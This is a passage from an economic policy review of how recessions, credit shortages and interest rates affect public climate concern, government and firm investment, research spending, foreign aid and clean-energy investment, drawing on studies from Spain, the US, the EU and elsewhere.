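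Kenny (2019), in *Economic conditions and support for the prioritisation of environmental protection*, examined which part of a recession affects this support. He used surveys from 21 countries and territories, mostly in Europe and the Americas, from before and after the crisis. Respondents chose between protecting the environment, even if it meant slower growth and fewer jobs, and putting growth and jobs first. Support for the environment fell where unemployment rose, but changes in economic growth or in output per person had no effect. This is a problem for an argument that relies on growth, because output can recover while many people are still out of work.

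### Following the same people

Most of these studies compared places, and the later surveys sampled different people from the earlier ones. If the answers from a county change, its residents may have changed their minds, or the second survey may have reached more skeptics. A panel study avoids this problem by surveying the same people again and comparing each person's answers over time, so fixed traits such as upbringing can't explain a change.

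Matto Mildenberger and Anthony Leiserowitz questioned about 1,000 Americans in 2008 and again in 2011. According to Aton, neither local unemployment, falling home prices nor the harm people said the recession had done them significantly reduced their concern about the climate. Instead, people turned against climate policy where their member of Congress had begun to vote against environmental bills. NCEL's *Policy Update* calls this correlation strong.

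Mildenberger's explanation is that voters take cues from politicians. In 2008 the Republican presidential candidate, John McCain, had a climate policy. A year later, many Republicans were calling climate science a hoax. The explanation seems plausible for Republican voters, but members of Congress also respond to their voters, so the correlation does not show whose views changed first. The recession might also have encouraged politicians to turn against climate policy.

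Meyer (2022), in *Do economic conditions affect climate change beliefs and support for climate action?*, also followed the same Americans after the recession and reached the opposite conclusion. Among people in the labor force, each extra percentage point of local unemployment lowered the chance of believing that climate change was real and required action by 3 to 5 points. The effect on everyone else was much smaller, which may be part of the reason Mildenberger and Leiserowitz missed it. Still, Meyer's estimate looks high. If about two-thirds of adults are in the labor force, a rise of 5 points in unemployment would lower belief by 10 to 17 points across the population. That could account for the entire fall in Pew's polls without any influence from politicians or the media.

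Panels can also miss effects that a recession has on everyone. If a recession dominates the news and everyone thinks less about the climate, including people whose jobs are safe, a researcher who compares people who lost income with people who didn't will find no difference and may conclude that the recession had no effect. Kenny mentions this possibility when discussing Mildenberger and Leiserowitz. In a British experiment, he also found that drawing people's attention to the economy affected how urgently they wanted action on climate change. Rudolph and Gomm report that it made people who were not positive about the economy give environmental policy a lower priority.

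### Belief and priority since 2020

The pandemic was a much larger and more sudden shock than most recessions. Two teams surveyed the same British people before it and again in June 2020, and their results appear to conflict. *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) tested the idea that people can worry about only so much at once, and found little sign that concern about the climate had diminished. *COVID-19 led to a decline in climate and environmental concern* (Beiser-McGrath, 2022) concluded that concern had fallen.

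The two studies measured different things:

| What they measured in Britain | Change by June 2020 | Study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conviction that climate change is happening | slightly higher | Evensen and colleagues |
| Seriousness of climate change for "you and your family" (5-point scale) | down 0.10 | Evensen and colleagues |
| Priority for the environment over the economy (0 to 10) | down 0.26 to 0.28 | Beiser-McGrath |
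| Share naming climate or the environment as the most important issue | down about 1 percentage point | Beiser-McGrath |
| Share of tweets that mention "climate" | down from 0.145% to 0.064% | Evensen and colleagues |

British people kept believing in climate change but ranked it lower and talked about it less. The changes in priority were small for such a severe shock. Mass climate protests and the Australian wildfires, which took place between Evensen's surveys, may have offset some of the pandemic's effect.

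The change in priorities did not come mainly from people who had lost the most. In Beiser-McGrath's data, people who had kept their jobs gave the environment a lower priority than before, while people who were unemployed both before and during the pandemic gave it a higher one. He suggests that people were protecting what they had. Rudolph and Gomm followed Swiss residents from 2018 to 2021 and found that support for environmental policy fell across the whole population, but no more among those who lost work or income than among others. Comparing the two groups would not reveal this decline.

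Results from elsewhere in Europe were mixed. *Moral bandwidth and environmental concerns during a public health crisis* (2024) found no sign that the pandemic had crowded out environmental concern in Germany, and some sign that concern had increased. In Belgium, Verachtert, Stiers and Hooghe found that environmental concern fell most among people who gave high priority to the consequences of the pandemic. In an Austrian survey from May 2020, described in *Impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on the willingness to sacrifice*, people who were either very worried about the economic effects or not worried at all were the least willing to make sacrifices for the environment.

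When energy prices then rose, the costs of climate policy might have seemed hardest to bear. *The energy crisis differentially impacted Swiss and German citizens* (2024) found that support for renewable energy policies stayed stable in both countries, even though public attention shifted. One reason may be that people saw domestic wind and solar power as a way to avoid expensive imported gas. The result might not carry over to a carbon tax.

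In 2025, most people in the EU still took climate change seriously, but other issues ranked higher as priorities. In a survey for the European Commission early that year, 85% called climate change a serious problem, and 81% supported the goal of climate neutrality by 2050. In a survey for the European Parliament that winter, 43% chose rising prices and the cost of living when asked which issues the Parliament should address first. Defense, poverty and jobs came next, all ahead of climate change.

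### California's vote on waiting

In November 2010, Californians voted on Proposition 23, which would have suspended a 2006 state law requiring sharp cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. The suspension would have lasted until unemployment, then about 12%, fell to 5.5% or less and stayed there for a year. Before the vote, Kahn and Kotchen used the proposal as an example of how a recession could weaken the political will to carry out environmental laws.

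Voters rejected the measure against the state's climate law by about 62% to 38%, even though hardly anyone in the state had named the environment as the most important issue during the recession. This suggests that people can put jobs first and still vote to keep a climate law.

California is an unusually favorable place for such a test. Its voters lean Democratic, opponents of the measure outspent its supporters, and two Texas oil companies were among its prominent backers. Most of the law's costs were also yet to come, since the state's carbon market had not started. On the same day, voters approved Proposition 26, which made it harder for the state to impose some fees on polluters.

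California's unemployment rate did not fall to 5.5% until about 2016, so Proposition 23 would have suspended the law for at least five years. Voters were deciding whether to keep a law they already had. A society that has put off mitigation has to pass new and more expensive laws when most voters consider other concerns more urgent.

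## Checking what governments and firms cut in a recession

Budgets are a harder test than California's vote of what people will give up for the future, because money spent on one purpose can't be spent on another. Mitigation is long-horizon spending, which people need to do now although most of the benefits come a decade or more later. Infrastructure and research are too, and economists have decades of data on how recessions affect spending on them.

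Economists call spending procyclical if it rises in booms and falls in recessions, and countercyclical if it does the reverse. Procyclical long-horizon spending suggests that people do more for the future when they have more money, but it supports the argument for waiting only if booms add at least as much spending as recessions take away.

### A ratchet in developing countries

Governments spend on current items, such as wages and pensions, and on investment, such as roads and power lines. In *Current expenditure upswings in good times and public investment downswings*, Ardanaz and Izquierdo (2022) studied both kinds of spending in more than 100 developing countries and 30 developed ones between 1980 and 2014. They estimated separately how spending responded when output was above its trend and when it was below. A single estimate for all years could hide the fact that a government raises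 one kind of spending in good times and cuts the other in bad times.

In developing countries, that is what governments did. Current spending rose in good times and held steady in bad times, while public investment fell in bad times and did not rise in good ones. Here is what one boom and one recession would do to a budget, using invented numbers:

| | Wages, pensions and other current spending | Investment | Total |
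| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the boom | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Boom | 90 | 20 | 110 |
| Recession | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Total spending is back where it started, but investment has halved and the next boom will not restore it. Real budgets grow with the economy, so investment falls behind instead of disappearing.

One possible explanation is that governments lose access to credit. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Spending and the Cycle* (2018) describes how those that borrow heavily in a boom can find that nobody will lend to them in the recession. But poor creditworthiness, budget rules and unstable tax revenue each explained little of the pattern, according to *Current Expenditure Upswings in Good Times and Capital Expenditure Downswings* (2017), the working paper that preceded Ardanaz and Izquierdo's article.

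Politics explained more of the ratchet, which was stronger in countries with weak institutions and where politicians had less time left in office. The IDB reports that governments far from the end of their term neither raised current spending in good times nor cut investment in bad times, while governments close to an election did both. Politicians lose fewer votes by cancelling a road that would have opened in six years than by cutting pay this year. Election timing is fairly good evidence that politics affects these choices, because most countries set election dates before anyone knows a recession is coming, although a recession can also bring a government down early.

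### Public investment in rich countries

Ardanaz and Izquierdo did not find the ratchet in developed countries, where on average neither kind of spending followed the business cycle. The effect also faded in countries with good institutions. These findings favor the argument for waiting more than any others in this research, because they suggest that a richer and better-governed world might protect long-term spending in hard times.

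Public investment can hold steady through recessions and still shrink as a share of output over decades. *The Decline in Public Investment* (Delgado-Téllez, Gordo and colleagues, 2020) covers 22 rich countries from 1960 to 2018. These countries became much richer over that period, and their social spending roughly tripled as a share of output, but public investment fell to about 3% of output in both the European Union and the United States. Public investment tended to fall after periods of faster growth in social spending.

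Some of this decline is harmless. A country that already has a motorway network doesn't need to build it again, and some governments sold their telephone and energy companies, which then made their own investments. But Delgado-Téllez and colleagues cite research finding that privatization can't explain the continuous decline. They give more weight to aging populations, which need more spending on pensions and health care. If they are right, a society can get richer for sixty years and still devote a smaller share of its income to public investment, because other public spending grows faster.

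They also tested whether budget rules were to blame, since a government that has to meet a deficit limit may cut whatever is easiest. The rules did restrain investment, but they restrained social spending more, which indirectly left more room for investment. So the evidence against budget rules in general is weak, even if a badly designed rule can do harm.

### Spain after 2008

In Spain, a rich country, public investment did fall with the economy. *Trends and Patterns in Public Investment in Spain*, by Villaverde and Maza, reports that it fell from 11.9% of public spending in 2007 to 4.6% in 2016. That share could have fallen partly because other spending, such as unemployment benefits, rose, but investment also fell from 5.1% of GDP in 2009 to 2.1% in 2017.

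Spain only partly fits the ratchet pattern. Its public investment grew by 6.1% a year from 2000 to 2008, faster than private investment. It also rose as a share of GDP at the start of the crisis, when the government tried to limit the recession with a building program called Plan E. Public investment began to collapse in 2010, after the government turned to reducing its deficit. This timing suggests that budget pressure reduced public investment more than the recession itself did.

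Public investment in Spain did not recover when growth returned. From 2014 to 2017, private investment rose by 4% a year while public investment fell by 0.1% a year. Álvarez and Uxó (2024), in *Public Investment and Structural Transformation in Spain*, report that the economy grew solidly from 2015 to 2019 but that governments held investment down to shrink the deficit quickly. For a decade, public investment was too low to replace what wore out. The share of public infrastructure more than twenty years old rose from 11% in 2007 to 22.5% in 2016.

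Public investment began to recover only after the pandemic, when the European Union offered Spain about €77 billion in grants and up to €83 billion in loans. The pandemic also caused a severe recession, but this time public investment rose. At the end of 2023, it was still 40% lower than in 2009.

Measuring from 2009 makes the cuts look larger, because that year's figure includes Plan E. Spain had also built regional airports and roads it didn't need, so some cuts were sensible. But the government also cut investment in public education, which fell by 40% between 2007 and 2011, about twice as much as public investment overall.

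### The credit squeeze inside Spanish firms

Spain's firms were also short of money. In *Survive Another Day*, Garicano and Steinwender (2016) asked whether the banking crisis made these firms favor investments that pay off quickly. A machine may earn more than an advertising campaign but take many years to do so, and a firm that can't borrow may go bankrupt first. So the firm buys less machinery than it would if it were sure of surviving, even if its managers care about the future as much as ever.

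Credit became scarce during a recession, when firms also had fewer customers. Having fewer customers is reason enough to invest less. Comparing a struggling firm with a healthy one can't separate the two causes, because the struggling firm may have lost both its customers and its bank loans.

Garicano and Steinwender instead compared different investments by the same firm in the same year. They used a yearly survey of about 1,800 Spanish manufacturers, with data from 2003 to 2010, and estimated an equation of this form:

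log(investment) = b × (crisis × durability) + firm-and-year effect + category effect

Crisis is 1 from 2008 onward and 0 before. Durability is 1 divided by the share of its value that an investment loses each year. The firm-and-year effect accounts for anything that changes all of a firm's investments equally in a given year, such as a drop in orders. The category effect accounts for firms always spending more on some things than on others. With both accounted for, b measures whether the crisis shifted spending away from durable investments.

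They estimated b at −0.02, so each extra unit of durability lowered investment by about 2 percentage points. The last column applies this to each category:

| Investment | Value lost each year | Durability | Extra fall compared with advertising |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advertising | 60% | 1.7 | none |
| Software and computers | 30% | 3.3 | 3 points |
| Research | 20% | 5 | 7 points |
| Vehicles | 16% | 6.3 | 9 points |
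| Machinery | 12% | 8.3 | 13 points |
| Office equipment | 10% | 10 | 17 points |

The paper expresses the 17-point gap as a tax, using a standard model in which each additional piece of equipment earns less than the one before. In that model, cutting back by 17% raises the return on the next piece by about 12%. The credit squeeze was therefore equivalent to a tax of about 11% on the return from the longest-lived capital, which would cancel that rise.

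Weak demand could still distort the result if it affected durable and short-lived investments differently. A temporary slump should reduce advertising more than machinery purchases, because a campaign has to earn back its cost while customers are scarce, whereas a machine will still be running when they return. If so, the estimate is too low. Uncertainty is a more serious problem, because a firm that is unsure about the future may delay buying machinery even when its bank is willing to lend.

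Foreign-owned firms in Spain went through the same recession as Spanish-owned firms, but many could get money from a parent company abroad. Spanish-owned firms shifted away from durable investments, while foreign-owned firms showed no significant shift. Garicano and Steinwender found a similar result when they looked only at firms that belonged to corporate groups, which makes it less likely that the difference arose because Spanish-owned firms were smaller or more isolated. The shift was also larger in firms that had a lot of short-term bank debt in 2007 and so had to renew their loans just as lending collapsed.

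This is strong evidence that credit shortages alone can make firms sacrifice long-term investment. The size of the effect is less certain. The pattern appears only in comparisons within firms, probably because a few large firms dominate the simple averages. In those averages, spending on advertising fell by 21% and on office equipment by only 10%. The 11% figure also depends on the model, and the data end in 2010, too early to tell whether the firms caught up.

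### Research spending

Recessions should in theory be a good time for research. A firm loses less output by moving an engineer from production to a new product when it has few orders to fill, and recessions don't seem to make researchers less inventive. If firms reasoned this way, they would do more research in recessions, and the technology that later generations are supposed to use for cheaper mitigation would keep improving.

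American firms have usually cut research and development (R&D) in recessions. Barlevy (2005), in *Why Don't Recessions Encourage More R&D Spending?*, looked at industrial R&D from 1954 to 2002. Either spending or the number of scientists and engineers fell in every recession except in the early 1980s.

Credit can't be the whole explanation. Firms with at least 5,000 employees did 81% of the research that private industry paid for and carried out between 1957 and 1998, and such firms can usually borrow. Barlevy also found that research growth fell more in recessions at firms with at least $50 million in cash than at other firms. His explanation is that a new product earns the most before rivals learn from it and make something better. Firms want those early years to fall in a boom, so they do the research in a boom too. In *On the Cyclicality of Research and Development* (2007), he argued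 that this makes research more procyclical than is good for society.

French data suggest that tight credit leads some firms to cut research in recessions. Aghion, Askenazy and colleagues (2012) studied 13,000 French firms from 1994 to 2004 in *Credit Constraints and the Cyclicality of R&D Investment*. Firms with ready access to credit gave research a larger share of their investment in downturns, as the theory predicts. When credit was tighter, that share fell in downturns instead, but only in industries that rely heavily on outside finance or have few buildings and machines to offer as collateral.

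The French and American results conflict less than they seem to, because research spending can fall and still become a larger share of a shrinking total. Crouzet and Eberly (2026), in *R&D Uncertainty and Cycles*, found a similar pattern in American data from 1950 to 2024. Private research spending followed the ups and downs of output less closely than spending on equipment and buildings did (correlations of 0.45 and 0.73). As a share of output, research spending held steady in most recessions and rose in those of 2008 and 2020.

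They suggest that research holds up because a firm can learn whether a project will work only by doing it. A firm thinking of building a factory can wait and see what happens to the price of steel, but a drug company learns nothing about a new drug by postponing the trial. In the simplest version of their model, a firm goes ahead as long as the expected cost of finishing is below

(1 + ½σ²) × V

where V is the value of the finished project and σ measures how uncertain the cost is. If the project is worth $100 million and σ is 0.4, the firm will start even if it expects to spend $108 million. If σ rises to 0.6, it will start at an expected cost of up to $118 million. It can afford to do this because it can stop if the work goes badly, and the more uncertain the cost, the more that option is worth. The model shows that uncertainty could steady research spending, but Crouzet and Eberly did not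 test whether managers actually behave this way.

Furceri and Jalles (2019), in *Fiscal Counter-cyclicality and Productive Investment*, compared 25 industries in 18 rich countries between 1985 and 2012. Where governments loosened their budgets in downturns and tightened them in booms, industries that had trouble raising money spent more on research, and the effect was larger in recessions. This fits the French finding that tight credit makes some firms cut research.

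### Foreign aid after banking crises

Foreign aid, like mitigation but unlike roads and research, mostly benefits people who can't vote in the country that pays for it. Aid also matters to the argument for waiting, because if rich countries skip mitigation and help poor countries develop instead, as Schelling proposed, they will need to maintain their aid budgets through a crisis.

Dang, Knack and Rogers (2013), in *International aid and financial crises in donor countries*, studied 24 donors from 1977 to 2010. After a banking crisis, a donor's aid fell at least 28% below what it would otherwise have been, reaching its lowest point about a decade later. This fall came on top of any effect of lower national income, partly because governments had spent heavily on the crisis and were left with large debts.

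Estimates of how much aid falls vary. An earlier version with data to 2007, which Oxfam quoted on its blog, put the fall at 20% to 25%. The best-known examples come from the Nordic banking crisis of 1991. Adjusted for inflation, aid fell by 10% in Norway, 17% in Sweden and 62% in Finland, according to Mascarenhas (2025), *The Impacts of Donor Financial Crises*. But the Center for Global Development pointed out that the end of the Cold War had just removed one of the main reasons for giving aid. After removing such broad trends from the data, the economist Emmanuel Frot estimated that the 2008 crisis might reduce global aid by 13%.

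Debt doesn't explain which aid governments cut. Mascarenhas extended the data to 2018 and found that aid through international bodies such as the World Bank fell further, and for longer, than aid that donors gave directly. Donors have less control over how international bodies spend the money. Within direct aid, the share that recipients had to spend on the donor's own goods rose. So budget pressure seems to determine how much governments cut, while politics leads them to cut the aid that least benefits people at home.

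Governments could still choose whether to cut aid. Ireland cut its planned aid for 2009 by 24% and Iceland stopped making new commitments, while the United States, Britain and Canada promised to maintain or increase their aid, according to *Foreign Aid in Hard Times* (2011). The United States and Britain made these promises even though they also had severe banking crises, but promises are weaker evidence than actual spending.

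### Whether booms make up for the cuts

Returning to normal spending does not make up for years of low spending. Spain's public investment averaged 4.2% of GDP from 1986 to 2009 and then close to 2% for about a decade. Ten years at the lower rate leave a gap of about 22% of one year's GDP. If investment went back to 4.2%, the gap would stop growing but would not close. Closing it over another ten years would take investment of about 6.4% of GDP a year.

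Few of these studies found that growth reversed the cuts made in a recession. Governments in developing countries put the extra money from a boom into current spending, so faster growth alone won't restore the investment they cut. Firms ought to benefit more from the easier credit in an upturn, but Aghion and colleagues found that firms short of credit cut research sharply in recessions and did not raise it by as much in upturns.

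Private research in the United States has done much better, growing from about 1% of private output in 1950 to about 7% today with only brief interruptions during recessions. Total foreign aid also rose between 1977 and 2018 despite the crises, although donors' incomes rose too. Long-term spending can clearly grow as societies get richer. It seems to grow most reliably when the people who pay for it also profit from it, as firms do from their research, but most mitigation doesn't meet that condition.

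Delayed mitigation is also harder to make up than delayed road building, because emissions during the delay use up part of the carbon budget. A government that paused mitigation during a recession and then returned to its old pace would miss its target.

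## Following clean-energy investment through booms and recessions

Roads, research and foreign aid only resemble mitigation. Clean energy is a large part of mitigation itself, and since 2006 investors and governments have had to decide whether to keep paying for it through two recessions, a steep rise in interest rates and two energy crises. Here is roughly what happened in each period:

| Period | World economy | Clean-energy spending | Climate policy | Carbon emissions |
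| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2006–2013 | boom, then a deep recession | venture capital collapsed; spending on wind and solar plants peaked in 2011 | stimulus, then subsidy cuts | fell in 2009, rebounded in 2010 |
| 2020–2021 | short but very deep recession | held up | more stimulus, a small part of it green | fell in 2020, rebounded in 2021 |
| 2022–2024 | inflation and high interest rates | rose, although developers cancelled some wind farms | new subsidies in the United States | rose slowly |
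| 2025–2026 | steady growth, then war in the Middle East | rose overall, fell for renewable power | retreat in the United States | rose in 2025, set to dip in 2026 |

The table can't show what would have happened without the downturns, and most of the disagreement is about that.

### The clean-technology bust

Venture capital funds buy stakes in young companies, expecting most to fail and one or two to earn enough to cover the losses. They put $1.75 billion into clean-technology start-ups in 2006, more than $5 billion in 2008 and $2 billion in 2013, according to *Venture Capital and Cleantech* (Gaddy, Sivaram and O'Sullivan, 2016). Founders started 75 such companies in 2007 and 24 in 2013. The funds lost more than half of the $25 billion they had invested from 2006 to 2011.

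Gaddy and colleagues concluded that most failures of clean-technology start-ups had little to do with the economy. The companies needed too much money for too long, and then had to sell a commodity in competition with cheap natural gas and Chinese solar panels. The financial crisis did make money for factories scarce just as the clean-technology companies needed it, but software and medical start-ups that raised money in the same years faced the same crisis and did better. More than 90% of the clean-technology companies that funds first backed after 2007 failed to return even the original investment. Within clean technology, companies developing new materials or chemical processes returned about a sixth of the money invested, while clean-energy software companies returned three and a half times the investment.

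That pattern doesn't fully rule out the credit crunch as a cause, because a credit shortage hurts companies that need a lot of money for a long time the most. Van den Heuvel and Popp (2022), in *The Role of Venture Capital and Governments in Clean Energy*, tested this with data on about 150,000 American start-ups. Digital energy companies needed roughly half as much capital as other clean-energy companies, yet those that raised their first large round after 2014 did just as badly.

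They also reasoned that if venture capital funds had been too short of money to back every good clean-energy company, the few they did back should have been exceptional. In software and biotech, companies with venture capital were 39 and 28 percentage points more likely than others, respectively, to be sold or listed on a stock market. In non-digital clean energy, the gap was 11 points for companies founded from 2003 to 2009 and close to zero for later ones. So funds don't seem to have turned away many companies that would have succeeded, although the test can't rule out that credit mattered.

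Van den Heuvel and Popp blame weak demand, which depended on climate policy. In January 2010 the Republican Scott Brown unexpectedly won a Senate seat in Massachusetts, which made a national carbon market very unlikely. Clean-energy companies made up 4.9% of start-ups that received a first large funding round in the nine months before the election and 3.7% in the nine months after. The companies that raised money before the election also did worse on several measures than those that raised it afterward, as one would expect if investors had become pickier. The comparison includes only 34 clean-energy companies, so a few unusual ones could have produced much of the difference.

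Even if politics caused the bust, the recession may have influenced the politics. American unemployment was close to 10% when Massachusetts voted, and Kahn and Kotchen's evidence suggests that unemployment made climate change less of a priority.

### Stimulus in the United States

The United States responded to the same recession with its largest investment in clean energy up to that time, more than $90 billion in the Recovery Act of February 2009. Aldy (2013), in *A Preliminary Assessment of the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act's Clean Energy*, compares this with a Clinton administration proposal to spend $6.3 billion over five years. More than $25 billion of the 2009 money went to renewable power, about $24 billion to transport and nearly $20 billion to energy efficiency.

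Aldy, who helped design the package, describes how the recession shaped it. Economists wanted a stimulus that was "timely, targeted, and temporary", and the administration wanted to spend three-quarters of the whole package within eighteen months. Nuclear plants were a poor fit because they take about a decade to license and build. Long-distance power lines were also difficult, mainly because people had to agree on routes and on who would pay. Taxing emissions would have been more efficient than subsidizing the alternatives, but a stimulus is supposed to put money into the economy. A recession can therefore raise spending on mitigation while favoring projects that are quick to build.

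Some of the money replaced private lending that had dried up. *Recovery Act and Clean Energy* describes how $4.6 billion in federal loan guarantees helped build the first five large photovoltaic solar plants in the United States. Private lenders then financed the next 28. Panels also became much cheaper in those years, so the guarantees were not the only reason, but they helped give lenders a record of earlier plants to look at. The solar manufacturer Solyndra, which also had federal loan guarantees worth about $500 million, went bankrupt in 2011.

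The White House (2016) estimated that the $90 billion in stimulus spending on clean energy drew in another $150 billion, mostly from private investors. Some of them would have invested anyway, so that figure doesn't measure what the stimulus added. An academic review by Mundaca and Richter was positive overall about the renewable energy programs. Without the recession there would have been no stimulus, and Congress seems unlikely to have approved that much for clean energy in an ordinary year. But it might have been more willing to pass a carbon price, which would have lasted longer.

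### Spain and Italy

Spain paid owners of wind and solar plants a guaranteed price for their electricity, which for solar was well above the market price. Payments to solar plants rose from €215 million in 2007 to about €3.3 billion in 2013. Meanwhile, the government kept household electricity prices below the cost of supply, and the accumulated shortfall reached €25.5 billion by the end of 2012. The European Environment Agency's *Case study Spain* attributes the shortfall mainly to the regulated prices, so the recession was not the only cause.

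The government responded by cutting support. In July 2010 it announced plans to pay new ground-mounted solar plants 45% less. IISD's *Fiscal deficit forces Spain to slash renewable energy subsidies* reports that rumors of cuts for existing plants had already frozen new investment. The government then cut support for existing plants by limiting how much electricity could earn the guaranteed price, shortening the period of support and taxing generation. Plants that concentrate sunlight to make steam had a similar history. According to *The Role of Public Finance in CSP*, the government had set no limit on how many of these plants could claim support, support cost more than planned as the economy weakened, and the retroactive cuts badly damaged investors' confidence.

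Growth rates in *Energy subsidies at times of economic crisis* (Mahalingam and Reiner, 2016) imply that output fell by about 8% in Italy and about 6% in Spain between 2007 and 2013. Both governments cut support for renewables, yet Italy stayed on course for its 2020 renewables target while renewable energy stopped growing in Spain. If the depth of the recession had decided the outcome, Italy should have done worse. Spain's unpaid electricity bill is a better explanation, although the two countries also differ in many other ways.

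Mahalingam and Reiner also point out that both countries took on most of their subsidy commitments after the crisis began, because the cost of solar panels fell faster than governments lowered the guaranteed price. Spending on renewables rose in the recession, then fell when the subsidies had to be paid, much as Spanish public investment did. Spain eventually passed its target in 2020, helped by new auctions and the pandemic, which reduced energy use.

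### How much of the carbon price fall was the recession

The European Union's carbon market limits the total emissions of power stations and factories, which must hand in an allowance for each ton they emit. In a recession, factories produce less and need fewer allowances, so the price should fall. It fell from almost €30 a ton in mid-2008 to less than €5 in mid-2013.

In *Causes of the EU ETS price drop*, Koch, Fuss and colleagues (2014) estimated how closely monthly changes in the EU carbon price followed economic confidence, fuel prices, renewable electricity and the supply of foreign carbon credits. A 1% fall in an index of economic confidence was associated with a fall of about 1.2% in the carbon price. Yet all the factors together explained only about 10% of the variation in monthly price changes. Of that explained variation, economic conditions accounted for about 40% and wind and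 solar power for 23%.

The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's press release *Carbon price drop* (2014) attributed at most 10% of the decline in the carbon price to the recession and renewables. But explaining monthly variation is different from explaining a five-year fall. Suppose a steady cause lowers the price by 3% every month, while news moves it up or down by 10% at random. Over five years, the steady cause would lower the price from €30 to about €5. It would explain the whole fall but none of the monthly variation, because its effect is the same every month.

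The timing suggests that the recession caused much of the early fall in the carbon price. The price roughly halved during the financial crisis, then stayed near €15 for two years before halving again in 2011. When Koch and colleagues added announcements about climate policy to their equation, it explained 44% of the monthly variation in price. Some announcements of plans to tighten the market coincided with price falls, perhaps because traders did not believe the plans. Koch and colleagues warn that monthly data are too coarse to link a price change firmly to a single announcement.

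The downturn did reduce emissions. Gloaguen and Alberola (2013), in *Assessing the factors behind CO2 emissions changes*, attributed about 300 million tons of the roughly 1.1 billion ton reduction at sites in the carbon market to the downturn, and 600 to 700 million tons to renewable energy and better energy efficiency. But when a factory closed for a year, someone could use its spare allowances later, so some of the emissions were only postponed unless the EU cancelled the surplus.

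### The rebound of 2010

World emissions from fossil fuels and cement fell by 1.4% in 2009 and grew by 5.9% in 2010, as Peters, Marland and colleagues (2012) reported in *Rapid growth in CO2 emissions after the 2008–2009 global financial crisis*. The worst recession since the 1930s left emissions in 2010 only about 2% lower than if they had grown in both years at the decade's average rate of 3.1%.

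Rich countries' emissions fell by 7.6% in 2009 and regained less than half of that in 2010, while developing countries' emissions grew throughout. A recession on its own mostly idles existing power plants and cars until the economy recovers. The oil crises of the 1970s had a more lasting effect because energy stayed expensive for years, which gave people a reason to replace equipment and change fuels. After 2008, energy prices soon eased and governments spent heavily to restore growth.

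### The pandemic

The same thing happened on a larger scale in 2020. World fossil emissions fell by about 5%, then rose by nearly as much in 2021.

Clean-energy investment did much better in the 2020 recession than after 2008. The world added more renewable power capacity in 2020 than in any earlier year, partly because developers in China and the United States were hurrying to meet subsidy deadlines. Interest rates were close to zero. Many projects also had contracts that guaranteed their income, so a fall in electricity demand did not ruin them. The European carbon price dropped by more than a third in March but recovered by the summer, after earlier reforms had begun to remove surplus allowances.

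The green share of the spending announced in 2020 depends on whether emergency support is included. Brian O'Callaghan and Em Murdock of Oxford University counted $14.6 trillion of spending announced that year by the fifty largest economies. Most of it was emergency support, such as wages for people who could not work. About $1.9 trillion was for long-term recovery, and $341 billion of that was green, which is 18% of the recovery money but only 2.3% of the total. Clean energy had received more than an eighth of the American stimulus package of 2009. The European Union went further than most in 2020 and required its members to devote at least 37% of their plans under its main recovery fund to climate goals.

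Stimulus raised clean-energy spending in both recessions, which counts against the idea that hard times always crowd it out. This happened because governments could borrow cheaply and chose to do so. A poor country in a debt crisis doesn't have that option, and Spain didn't have it after 2010.

### Why interest rates hurt wind and solar more than gas

From 2022 to 2023, central banks raised interest rates steeply to bring down inflation. The US Federal Reserve raised its rate from near zero to more than 5%. There was no global recession, but wind and solar developers struggled more than they had during the pandemic.

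A wind farm's owner pays for nearly everything before it produces any electricity, whereas the owner of a gas plant pays mostly for fuel, year by year. For each dollar borrowed at interest rate r and repaid in equal amounts over n years, the yearly repayment is

r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Over 25 years, this is 6.4 cents at 4% interest and 8.6 cents at 7%. The next table applies it to invented plants that cost about the same at the lower rate:

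| | Wind farm | Gas plant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Construction cost for each megawatt-hour (MWh) produced per year | $1,000 | $200 |
| Fuel and running costs per MWh | $20 | $70 |
| Total cost per MWh at 4% interest | $84 | $83 |
| Total cost per MWh at 7% interest | $106 | $87 |

The rise in interest rates increases the cost of wind power by 26% and gas power by 5%. If the gas plant's fuel and running costs then rise by 27%, the two cost the same again. Something like this happened in 2022, when Russia cut gas deliveries to Europe. This helps explain why high interest rates did not stop the growth of clean energy.

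Offshore wind suffered most because developers had agreed to sell electricity at a fixed price years before they bought the turbines. The Swedish company Vattenfall stopped work on a large British wind farm in July 2023, saying that costs had risen by as much as 40%. A few months later the Danish company Ørsted abandoned two projects off New Jersey. Higher interest rates were one reason, but steel, turbines and installation ships had also become more expensive. No offshore developer bid in a British government auction in September 2023 because the maximum price was too low for them to build. The government raised it by two-thirds for the next auction, and developers came back.

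Interest rates usually fall in recessions and rise in booms, so borrowing costs can make clean-energy investment countercyclical, as long as lenders are still willing to lend. Growth makes people richer, but it also tends to push up interest rates, which makes mitigation with high upfront costs more expensive.

On the other hand, growth might help the poorest countries borrow by making lenders trust them more. Companies in developing countries other than China pay at least twice as much for finance as those in rich countries, according to the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Investment 2026*. With financing at 8%, electricity from the wind farm in the example would cost $114 per MWh. Ralph De Haas and his co-authors surveyed more than 10,000 firms in emerging markets and found that those short of credit invested less in cleaner machinery and vehicles. If these countries get richer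 and can borrow more cheaply, mitigation there will cost less, which favors waiting, but cheaper loans from rich countries could lower the cost without the wait.

Investors as a whole kept investing in green projects when rates rose. Bonds with green or similar labels grew from 5% of the debt securities held in the euro area in early 2021 to 13.9% in mid-2025, according to *Investing for tomorrow* (Ushchev and Wolff, 2026). The increase reflects a growing market for such labels, so it is only indirect evidence of how much was built.

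### Policy retreats and a second energy crisis

The IEA expects the world to invest $2.2 trillion in clean energy and $1.2 trillion in oil, gas and coal in 2026. The clean-energy figure includes power grids, efficiency and nuclear power. Clean investment is growing by 7% in advanced economies and in China and by 4% elsewhere. The World Economic Forum's *Energy Transition Index 2026* (2026) cites a record $2.3 trillion for 2025 from BloombergNEF, a research firm that counts somewhat differently from the IEA.

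Spending on renewable power plants has fallen each year since 2024, to about $665 billion, but as costs fall, less money can still buy more capacity. Adding a gigawatt of solar power cost about $3 billion in 2015 and $0.7 billion in 2025, a decline of more than 13% a year. Solar investment is falling from about $400 billion in 2025 to $365 billion in 2026. If costs keep falling at their past rate, the smaller sum will buy about 5% more capacity. Grid spending is up by nearly 20%, but this overstates the growth in what is being built, because part of the increase comes from higher prices for transformers and cables.

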